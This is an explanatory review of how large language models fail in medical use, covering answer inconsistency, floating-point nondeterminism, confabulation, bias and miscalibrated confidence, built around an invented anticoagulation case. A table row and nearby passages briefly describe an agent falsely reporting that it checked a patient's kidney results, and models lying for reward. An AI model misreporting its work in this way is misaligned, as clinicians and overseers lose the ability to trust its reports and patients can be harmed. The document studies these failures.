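# Reliability limits of large language models in medicine: inconsistent answers, confabulation, bias and miscalibrated confidence

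## How a language model answers a medical question, and four ways it can fail

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, these models have spread through medicine. Patients ask chatbots about symptoms, software drafts consultation notes, and doctors put treatment questions to services that answer in prose. Rejeleene and Mehta (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a primer for clinicians, name three products doctors may already have encountered: ChatGPT, the documentation assistant Ambience and the decision-support tool OpenEvidence. Most such medical products are based on general models built for all sorts of tasks, and they have the same faults as those models. Four faults directly affect patients: answers that change for no medical reason, fabricated content, bias, and stated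 confidence that does not match accuracy.

An invented patient, Mrs. Berger, can illustrate all four failures. She is 74 and weighs 70 kg. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, and takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, to prevent a stroke. Three days ago a stomach ulcer bled, and doctors stopped the bleeding by sealing the vessel through an endoscope. She has not taken apixaban since and now wants to go home. The ulcer may bleed again if she restarts the drug too soon, but a clot may reach her brain if she waits too long.

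### From question to answer

Suppose her doctor types the case into a chatbot and asks whether to restart the drug. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In November 2025, OpenAI's tokens averaged about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to *GPTs for Those Who Know and Love OLS*, a tutorial for health researchers (Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali, 2026). GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers that encodes its meaning and place in the text. A mechanism called attention then computes how much each earlier token should influence the prediction of the next.

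The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities: a token *w* with score *s*(*w*) receives exp(*s*(*w*)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Suppose the answer so far is "I would", and only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: 2.0 for "restart", 1.5 for "hold" and 0.3 for "consider". Their probabilities are then about 56%, 34% and 10%.

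The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end. This loop does not include checking sentences against the medical literature. The software may take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. If it draws "hold" early on, every later token depends on a text that already contains "hold", and the reasons that follow tend to be reasons for holding.

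The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next token better. Rejeleene and Mehta liken this stage to medical school. They also show that a model trained mostly on data from specialist referral hospitals may link calf pain so strongly to a clot in the lung that it suggests one for a young, active patient with a strained muscle.

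A pretrained model continues text and does not yet answer questions well. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes a second stage that trains the model on sample questions with suitable responses. The next stage is preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. This method has a clear weakness for medicine, since a rater may prefer an answer that reads well to one that is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a further method that rewards verifiably correct answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. It also describes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The same loop produces these steps as tokens.

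### The backbone and the product around it

Mrs. Berger's doctor always uses a language model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. In a medical product, developers build search, tools, memory and rules around the language model. Retrieval augmentation fetches documents, such as a guideline on bleeding ulcers, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Tools are outside programs that the model can call, such as a dose calculator or the hospital's record system. Memory keeps information from earlier steps or visits and feeds it back into later ones. A language model that acts in steps by calling tools is called an agent. *A Survey of LLM-based Agents in Medicine* (Wang, Ma and colleagues,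 2025) found 60 studies of medical agents from 2022 to 2024.

A product can fail even though each part seems to have done its job. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The same sequence could affect Mrs. Berger's care if the retrieved document were an outdated ulcer guideline. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence of reliability holds only for the exact configuration tested. A hospital that changes the underlying model, the prompt or a tool therefore has to test the affected parts again.

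### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Reliability is broader and means that the system does its job dependably, over repeated use and in the conditions where people will use it. The medical literature often blurs the two. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, August 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated model answers for reliability. The studies measured six different things under that name: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency.

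Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take a stricter definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They split reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to rewording and technical faults, predictability (whether confidence tracks success) and safety (limited harm when the system fails). Their consistency measure shows why reliability cannot be measured by accuracy alone. They score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the system succeeds. A system that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and an even split scores 0.

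Researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. The newest models were from mid-2026. Over 24 months of releases, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Neither set of tasks is medical, so the result is a reason to test medical systems for reliability separately, but it can't be used to estimate how they would perform.

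Results from clinical cases also suggest that a more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested four models on treatment recommendations for 107 cases of liver, pancreatic and bile-duct disease, then repeated the question three times. Gemini 3 Pro departed from its first recommendation least often, in 12.8% of cases on average, and GPT-4o most often, in 30.2%. Yet GPT-4o agreed with the hospital's specialist team in 78 cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 72. A gap of six cases is too small to rank the two on accuracy, but the more consistent model showed no accuracy advantage. By contrast, in *User Beware*, a case series on drug dosing in kidney disease, OpenEvidence agreed with the published literature more often than five other products (94.3%) and also varied least between identical prompts,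 though its daily dose still varied by 50% on average.

### One patient, four failures

On Monday morning, Mrs. Berger's doctor consults a chatbot and gets the advice to restart her apixaban before she goes home. An hour later, a colleague pastes in the same text and gets the advice to wait a week. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) documents this kind of inconsistency in six models tested in March and April 2025. Each model answered five times about a 72-year-old woman whose bleeding ulcer doctors had cauterized. Three models mostly recommended restarting the drug and three mostly recommended holding it, but GPT-o1 and Grok 3 each gave the opposite of their usual recommendation in two of the five runs. Physicians disagree about these cases too, so the variation does not show that either answer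 is wrong. But a doctor who asks once sees only one answer, and none of the models' answers mentioned that the question was open.

The chatbot may also support its advice by citing a randomized trial that does not exist, complete with authors, journal and year. Fluent content that is false or unsupported by the source, like this citation, is called confabulation or, in many papers, hallucination. The advice may still be sound, because a model that predicts plausible text can attach a plausible citation to a correct recommendation as easily as to a bad one.

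Bias is harder to detect. Suppose the case summary describes Mrs. Berger as white. A counterfactual test changes that one word to "Black" and compares the answers. If the model recommends restarting in 70 of 100 runs with the first version and in 50 of 100 with the second, race has affected the advice, although it should have no bearing on the decision. The test needs many runs because a single pair of answers could differ through ordinary variation.

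Finally, the doctor asks what dose to restart. The chatbot answers 2.5 mg twice a day and adds that it is 95% sure. The usual dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day. The American labelling halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, which indicates weak kidneys. Mrs. Berger can meet at most one, so the chatbot's dose is wrong. The "95%" makes the error worse because it gives the doctor less reason to check. One error proves little about the chatbot's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy, because a well-calibrated chatbot would still get about one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong.

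Each of these failures can occur without the others. A model that answers 2.5 mg in every run is perfectly repeatable but always wrong. In the test by Landon and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended holding the drug in all five runs and OpenEvidence recommended restarting it in all five, so a doctor could not have used repeatability to choose between them. High average accuracy can hide unfairness. A model that gives the right advice to 95% of 900 white patients and 60% of 100 Black patients with the same medical features is right 91.5% of the time overall. A model that is right in 60% of cases and always reports 60% confidence has excellent calibration, even though it is wrong in 40% of cases.

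The failures also require different checks. Asking the same question again exposes unstable advice but not an error that the model repeats. Searching the literature exposes an invented trial. Bias and poor calibration show up only across many answers, which an individual doctor rarely collects.

### Where each failure matters most

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical systems by what they are allowed to do. Each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it.

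| Level | What the system may do | In Mrs. Berger's case |
|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain medical matters without personal advice | Explain what apixaban does |
| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract, structure and summarize information | List her medicines from the discharge note |
| L2, decision support | Recommend for one patient, without acting | Advise whether and when to restart |
| L3, supervised agent | Plan, call tools and prepare actions for a clinician's approval | Fetch her kidney results, draft the prescription and queue it for signature |

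Patient advice is supposed to stay at L0, but a question such as "can I take my blood thinner again?" immediately moves it to L2, often with no clinician involved. Misplaced confidence is the greatest danger there, because Mrs. Berger has little way to judge whether the answer is right, and how certain it sounds may decide whether she calls her doctor. If she mentions black stools, a sign of renewed bleeding, and the chatbot calmly suggests an appointment next week, it has advised less urgent care than she needs, which is called under-triage.

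In note writing, an L1 task, confabulation matters most, since the next clinician will rely on the note as a record. Omission matters almost as much, because a discharge summary that leaves out the ulcer could harm her as much as one that invents an allergy.

Ye and colleagues list consistency, calibration and fairness as the main challenges for decision support. Bias is probably the hardest failure for a clinician to catch. A doctor can look up a doubtful trial or ask the same question twice, but sees only the answer for Mrs. Berger, not the one the model would give for an otherwise identical patient from another demographic group.

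Inconsistency matters more with agents because small lapses accumulate over a chain of actions. If an agent needs twenty steps to collect results and draft an order, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 82% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with autonomy, because an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if nobody reviews its work. At L3 a clinician does review it. However, Ye and colleagues warn that busy clinicians accept some automated suggestions too readily and ignore others, so Mrs. Berger's prescription may be signed without anyone having checked the dose.

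## Why the same question gets different answers

Two doctors can enter the same text and get opposite advice because the software usually draws each token at random. Even without a random draw, rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change an answer. Rewording the question, updating the software or switching to a new version of the model can also change it.

### The random draw

Temperature, written *T*, controls how random the draw is. The softmax formula with temperature gives a token *w* with score *s*(*w*) the probability

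*P*(*w*) = exp(*s*(*w*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*(*v*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. At *T* = 1 this is the plain softmax formula. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token takes more of the probability. A higher temperature narrows the gaps and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

Suppose the only two tokens that can follow "I would" are "restart", with a score of 2.0, and "hold", with a score of 1.5. The scores matter only through their difference, 0.5, and at temperature *T* the probability of "restart" is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5/*T*)).

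| Temperature | "restart" | "hold" | Chance that five runs all give the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 56% | 44% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 38% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 97% |

The formula can't divide by a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. A real answer involves hundreds of draws, but the advice may depend on only one or two of them.

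Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how temperature affects the consistency of answers to medical exam questions. They gave small open models with 2 to 8 billion weights the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set, which come from the American medical licensing exam, and ran each question ten times. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model chose the same option in at least nine runs. On average, the models answered 64% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, 42% at 0.7 and 35% at 1.0. Results varied widely between models. MedLlama3, a model with extra medical training, reached 96% at the lowest temperature, while MedAlpaca, another medical model, fell to 17% at the highest.

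The average score barely showed this inconsistency. At a temperature of 0.3, MedAlpaca answered only half the questions consistently, yet it got about 34% right in every round, with a standard deviation of just over one percentage point. The questions it newly got wrong in a round roughly balanced those it newly got right, so a developer who looked only at the total would have thought the model was stable.

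Larger models were more consistent, at least on general knowledge. Three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion weights answered 96% to 99% of those questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3. Pinhanez and colleagues did not run these models on MedQA, and they warn that large models are more likely to have seen the test questions during training. The peer-reviewed version, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026), reports that small models typically answer 50% to 85% of questions consistently.

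### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the same input should always produce the same text, but it often doesn't because of how computers add. They store a language model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 does the same. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

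A language model computes each score through a huge number of such additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects a common explanation for the variation, which is that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Its test program multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the result was identical to the last digit every time.

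According to the article, the order of the additions depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, each processor core can work through a long sum on its own. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits one sum among several cores and combines the partial results. The different order changes the rounding, which can alter the last digits of a score. No text passes from one user's request to another's.

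Rounding differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. If "restart" scores 2.0001 and "hold" scores 2.0000, a rounding difference of 0.0002 can put "hold" ahead. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so it would then pick "hold", and the rest of the answer can differ greatly from one in which it picked "restart".

Thinking Machines demonstrated this with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The company gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and the company compared exact wording, so the 80 texts are not necessarily 80 different answers. In a medical answer, however,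 the two nearly tied options could just as well be different doses.

The remedy is to make the calculation batch-invariant, which means that each sum keeps the same order of additions whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the calculation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard. A hospital that runs its own model could accept that delay, but a doctor who uses a commercial chatbot cannot control how the provider's servers do the calculation.

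Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much variation an ordinary user would see. In May and June 2025, Nicholson sent everyday, non-medical prompts 20 or 30 times each to GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama. Identical answers every time would have given 3% to 5%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run of either model produced a new text. The local model handled one request at a time, so changing server load cannot explain its variation. The study is small and compares only words, but like the Thinking Machines test, it showed that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee a repeatable text.

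### When the conditions change

Repeatability is how closely answers agree when the same input is run again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the conditions change, such as the wording, software or hardware. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring each by how similar the answers are in meaning and by how stable the process that generates the tokens is. Measuring stability matters because a few runs can agree by luck even when two tokens are almost equally likely.

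Reproducibility is the harder standard, and models need to meet it in real use because patients don't word their questions the way a developer did in testing. In Nicholson's experiment, using synonyms or rephrasing the prompt at temperature zero raised the share of distinct texts from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama.

Medical tests show that neutral rewording can change a model's answer as well as the text. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked five small models 600 questions from three medical collections at temperature zero. Each question came in five versions: the original, a formal one, one in plain language, a bare one, and one that told the model to answer as a practicing physician. The consistency score was the share of versions that produced the model's most common answer. For the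 four models trained to follow instructions, it averaged 0.70 to 0.89, depending on the model and the collection. Phi-3 Mini gave the same answer to all five versions of only 19.5% of the licensing-exam questions, compared with 63.5% for Gemma 2.

A user might add the physician instruction hoping for better advice, but it cut Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on the exam questions to 26.5%, from 48.0% for the bare version. Hariprasad recommends avoiding such role-play prompts in health care, although the same prompt gave Llama 3.2 its best score on one collection, questions about research abstracts. All the models were small and had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room to reason. Current large models may well be more consistent. Wording that indicates a patient's social group can also bias the answers, which tests of neutral rewording cannot measure.

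*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability with 91 questions on hormone disorders in children. Minor changes in syntax shifted the accuracy of the three best models that answered both versions by no more than two percentage points, but each model gave the same answer to both versions for only 52% to 70% of the questions. As in the repeated exam trials, the models got a similar number of questions right each time, but often not the same ones.

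The researchers then kept the wording the same and ran four models at temperature zero on two machines with different builds of CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's graphics processors. The two machines gave the same answer to only 45% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model, though accuracy changed by less than five points. The second machine also had a different graphics processor, so the test doesn't show how much of the change came from the software. The models were also weak, getting about a third of the questions right when guessing among five options would get a fifth. A weak model probably has many near-ties between answers, so a better one should flip less often. Still, a hospital that moves a medical model to new hardware could change the model's answers without altering the model itself, and the overall score might not reveal it.

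The provider may also replace the model while the product keeps its name. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports an early example. Up to August 2023, ChatGPT gave advice with much the same meaning each time the researchers repeated their test case. In May 2024, it sometimes recommended an urgent cardiac stress test within two to three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. A clinic that had tested only the 2023 version would not have known that the advice on how soon the patient needed care had changed.

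### New wording or new advice

Counting distinct texts exaggerates the problem, because two differently worded answers can give the same advice. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) tried to separate differences in wording from differences in meaning. Five small models answered 100 consumer health questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of the answers were unique texts, but the average similarity in meaning between runs was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. Buskila concludes that most of the variation is paraphrase.

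That conclusion is plausible, but Buskila warns that the similarity measure gives high values even to texts that have little in common. It compares the words of two texts using numbers that represent their meaning in context. In the same study, every model's answers scored about 0.85 for similarity to expert-written reference answers, yet a separate language model that graded the same answers for correctness and safety gave them average scores of only 0.45 to 0.76 out of 1. If mediocre answers score 0.85 for similarity to good ones, 0.95 is less reassuring than it looks. "Restart apixaban today" and "restart apixaban next week" share most of their words, and in a long answer the difference would affect the score even less.

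*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of three models on patients' questions about lung and breathing problems, points out that a medically correct explanation can still be unsafe if it gives the wrong timing for seeking care. A useful consistency test therefore compares only the decision that matters in each answer, such as the drug, the dose or the urgency.

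Landon and colleagues asked six models to choose between two options in each of four common hospital decisions, including Mrs. Berger's bleeding ulcer. Each model answered each case in five separate sessions, for 120 answers in all. Four of the six recommended a blood transfusion for a patient with borderline hemoglobin. The models split evenly on whether to discharge a patient with a modest rise in creatinine. Five advised against bridging (giving a short-acting anticoagulant around a procedure) for a high-risk patient on apixaban. Every model except OpenEvidence changed its recommendation between sessions in at least one case.

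So the advice itself can change, not only its wording. The same change could lead an agent that files orders to file a different one. Five runs can reveal this instability but can't rule it out, because a model that gives its minority recommendation 10% of the time would still produce five identical answers in 59% of tests. Older results are therefore less reassuring. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a 2024 review, reports reproducibility of 90% to 100% in the studies that checked it, but some studies had repeated their questions only two or three times. Newer models still have this problem. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent model in the test on liver, pancreatic and bile-duct disease, sometimes departed from its first recommendation.

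### Would a deterministic model be safer?

A developer could remove the variation caused by random draws and rounding by setting the temperature to zero, using batch-invariant software and freezing the model version. An investigator could then reproduce the exact answer that misled a clinician, and a tester would know that a changed answer came from a changed input. A low temperature can also improve weak models. In the MedQA trials by Pinhanez and colleagues, BioMistral got 37.1% of the questions right at a temperature of 0.3 and 32.7% at 1.0. The much stronger MedLlama3 hardly changed, at 73.6% and 73.0%.

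A deterministic model can be wrong every time. An arbitrary error is a wrong answer that changes when the question is run again, while a systematic error recurs on every run. Suppose the right answer to a case is "hold", and the model gives "restart" a probability of 62% and "hold" 38%. With random draws at a temperature of 1, about 38 in 100 patients with this case get the right advice. At temperature zero the model always answers "restart", so none of them do. If "restart" were right, all of them would. Determinism therefore reduces errors when the model's most probable answer is correct and increases them when it isn't.

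In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) combined invented patients with symptom descriptions in Japanese and had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, choose one of ten actions for each, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Twenty-four combinations contained red flags, symptoms that call for urgent care, and for nearly all of these the least urgent acceptable action was a trip to the emergency department. Harada ran each of two prompt formats at temperatures of 0 and 1.

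| Urgent cases | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs agreeing with the most common action, narrative prompt | 44% | 91% |
| Runs agreeing with the most common action, structured prompt | 46% | 93% |
| Under-triage, narrative prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Under-triage, structured prompt | 99.7% | 100% |

At temperature zero, repeatability doubled but safety did not improve. The most common choice was self-care for a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, for swelling of the lips or face with throat discomfort, and for bleeding that was hard to stop.

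The 100% does not estimate how often a medical chatbot misses emergencies. Harada's prompts told the model to behave as a layperson and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice, so it may have imitated a patient who underestimates the danger. Harada also took the acceptable actions from the Japanese triage literature, without having clinicians judge each case. But these weaknesses affect both temperature settings equally, so the comparison between them still holds.

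In other tests, too, models' consistent answers were often wrong, so a doctor could not rely on consistency as a sign of accuracy. In the study by D'Amario and colleagues, Diabetica-7B, at a temperature of 0.3, chose the same option in all ten runs for 29 of the 91 questions, and 16 of those 29 answers were wrong. Gemma 2, Hariprasad's most consistent model on the licensing-exam questions, was the least accurate of the four instruction-trained models, at 40%.

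Setting the temperature to zero also does not protect against changes in how a case is presented. Harada's *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (2026) used the same kind of task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and presented each invented patient as either a short narrative or a list of attributes. At temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, the two formats led to different actions in 79% of urgent cases and 82% of non-urgent ones. The figures at the default temperature were almost the same. Format explains only part of this difference, because even with one format and a temperature of zero, just 53% to 57% of runs agreed with the most common action. Testers may miss the effect of format if they batch their prompts. In an early trial that ran both formats in one batch, the chosen actions matched in all 40 cases, and they differed only when Harada ran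 the prompts separately.

Making a model deterministic also removes the disagreement between runs that could have prompted a doctor to check the answer.

### When clinicians disagree too

Some variation may be legitimate, because clinicians are sometimes in equipoise, meaning there is real uncertainty about which of two options is better for a patient. Landon and colleagues wrote in a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that six human clinicians would probably disagree about their four cases too. On this view, a model that recommends restarting Mrs. Berger's apixaban in every run makes an open question look settled, and forcing all models to agree would strengthen that false impression.

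This is a good defense of disagreement between models, but a weaker defense of a model that contradicts itself. A doctor who prefers to restart the drug early can explain why, and another doctor can challenge the reasons. A model can reverse its advice because of a random draw or a rounding difference, which has nothing to do with Mrs. Berger's ulcer or her risk of stroke. The researchers were more surprised that models reversed their own advice than that they disagreed with one another.

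There is also little evidence that answers vary most where medicine is most uncertain. Shyr and colleagues compared answers to licensing-exam questions with answers to real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, which takes patients with rare conditions that have eluded diagnosis. Answers to the network's cases varied less, even though those cases were more clinically uncertain. The researchers suggest that the complex details of a real patient may narrow the range of answers a model is likely to give. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

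A chatbot can express equipoise better within a single answer. For Mrs. Berger, every answer could include the fact that clinicians disagree, along with the findings that favor restarting now and those that favor waiting. Without such an answer, clinicians can repeat the question or ask several models, as Landon and colleagues advise. That can reveal that the matter is unsettled, but the clinician still has to decide which answer to follow.

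## Why models fabricate content

A chatbot can cite a nonexistent trial to support restarting a patient's apixaban because language models generate likely text, and a citation with plausible authors, a well-known journal and a recent year is likely even if the trial doesn't exist. But a model can also answer "I don't know", so explaining fabrication also requires explaining why training so often leaves the model guessing instead.

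### What counts as confabulation

In a task that supplies a source, such as summarizing ward notes, confabulation is fluent content that the source does not support. In other tasks, it is fluent content that is false.

Neurologists first used the word "confabulation" for patients with memory disorders who fill the gaps with false memories without intending to deceive. Computer scientists more often say "hallucination", and they use it loosely. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford research group OATML, argues that the word has become too broad and now includes "almost every kind of being wrong". Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* objects that the word makes models look deranged when they are guessing, as a student does in an exam.

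In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at Oxford proposed a narrower term than "hallucination". They use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model was asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the correct answer, a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. They exclude errors learned from false training text, lies told for a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because these have different causes.

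Under the broader definition, an invented trial is a confabulation whether the model cites it in one run out of ten or in all ten. The distinction between arbitrary and systematic errors still matters because repeating the question exposes only the arbitrary ones. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for the computer scientist Adam Kalai in three attempts, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. A model that learned a false dose from a widely copied web page would repeat the same dose every time. In a 2024 University of Oxford statement, Farquhar called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind and said that his group's detection method, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, does not catch them.

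Several other failures can look like confabulation to a reader:

| Failure | What goes wrong | In Mrs. Berger's case |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The content is false or lacks support in the supplied source | The chatbot cites a trial that nobody ran |
| Outdated knowledge | The content was correct when someone wrote it | It repeats an ulcer guideline that a newer one has replaced |
| Faulty reasoning | The facts are right but the conclusion does not follow | It finds that she meets at most one of the conditions for a lower apixaban dose, then halves the dose |
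| Omission | Important information is missing | The discharge summary leaves out the ulcer |
| Lying | The model produces a falsehood for a reward although it has the right information | An agent reports that it checked her kidney results, though its log shows that the check failed |

Outdated advice is also false, but unlike fabricated content, it was once supported by a real document. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes that training text ends at a fixed cutoff date and includes outdated information. A doctor can trace outdated advice to its source and a newer guideline can correct it, whereas an invented trial has no source to trace.

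Lying is the hardest to distinguish from confabulation, because the text may be identical and only the information inside the model differs. *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* cites research in which models fabricated with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Such cases don't fit the description of a model guessing to fill a gap in its knowledge, and they fit that of a lie only if a reward explains them.

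### An invented citation that turns out to exist

Suppose the chatbot assembles a citation from a common surname, a leading journal, a likely year and a title about anticoagulants after ulcer bleeding, and a paper with exactly those details happens to exist. Farquhar and colleagues would not call this a confabulation, because the answer is correct. An older mathematical framework, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), can classify the same answer as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this framework has no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

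Under the broader definition, whether the citation is a confabulation depends on the task. If the doctor asked an open question, the citation is true, though only by luck. If the doctor asked for citations only from three attached guidelines and none of them lists the paper, the citation is a confabulation because the source doesn't support it.

A citation also implies that the paper supports the advice. If the real paper found that restarting early caused more bleeding, the chatbot has still fabricated the evidence, and a doctor who only checks that the paper exists will miss it. A citation that matches a real paper by luck also doesn't make the chatbot's next citation any more reliable.

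### Generating text and judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the most influential account of why models fabricate content, defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and attributes them to ordinary statistical causes. Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech wrote the preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

Their first premise is that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid. Any model that generates text can also serve as a judge: it accepts a text if it gives that text a high enough probability and rejects it otherwise. A model that produced only valid text, in the right proportions, would therefore also be a good judge. If the information needed to judge is missing, the model can't generate reliably either. The bound is

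err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

with these symbols:

- err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors.
- *E* is the set of plausible errors, *V* is the set of valid texts, and the bars mean the number of texts in each.
- err_iiv ("is it valid") is the judge's error rate on a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are random errors. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|.
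- *δ* is a calibration gap. It compares how often the model produces the texts that the judge accepts with how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

In a worked example, a model answers one question about the starting dose of each of 100 drugs for rare diseases. It has learned 80 of the doses and has no information about the other 20. Each question has 200 plausible wrong doses and two valid replies, the right dose and "I don't know", but the training distribution always gives the right dose. For each unknown drug, the model spreads its probability evenly over all 201 doses, so each gets 1/201. This is just under the threshold of 1/200, so the judge rejects every dose, including the right one. Right doses make up half the test, so the judge is wrong on half of 20% of the items, or 10%. The model produces the 80 learned doses as often as they occur in the training distribution,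 so *δ* is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.10 − 2/200 − 0 = 0.19, or 19%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

The model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" for the 20 drugs. Kalai and colleagues agree, and give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and declines everything else. The bound still holds because *δ* grows to 0.20. The judge now accepts the 80 learned doses and the 20 refusals, which make up all of the model's output but only 80% of the training distribution. The bound therefore falls to −0.01 and no longer requires any errors.

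The theorem shows that a model in this position can't both avoid errors and match its training text, not that every language model must fabricate. Pretraining favors matching the text, because whenever *δ* is above zero, the model could lower its training loss by scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down. According to the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't remove the problem. One likely reason is that such admissions reflect what the human writers did not know, which may differ from what the model has failed to learn.

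### Facts that appear once

The second premise is that models make some kinds of error more than others. They rarely misspell, because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. Other errors disappear with a better model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either two or three in each of ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen it can only guess.

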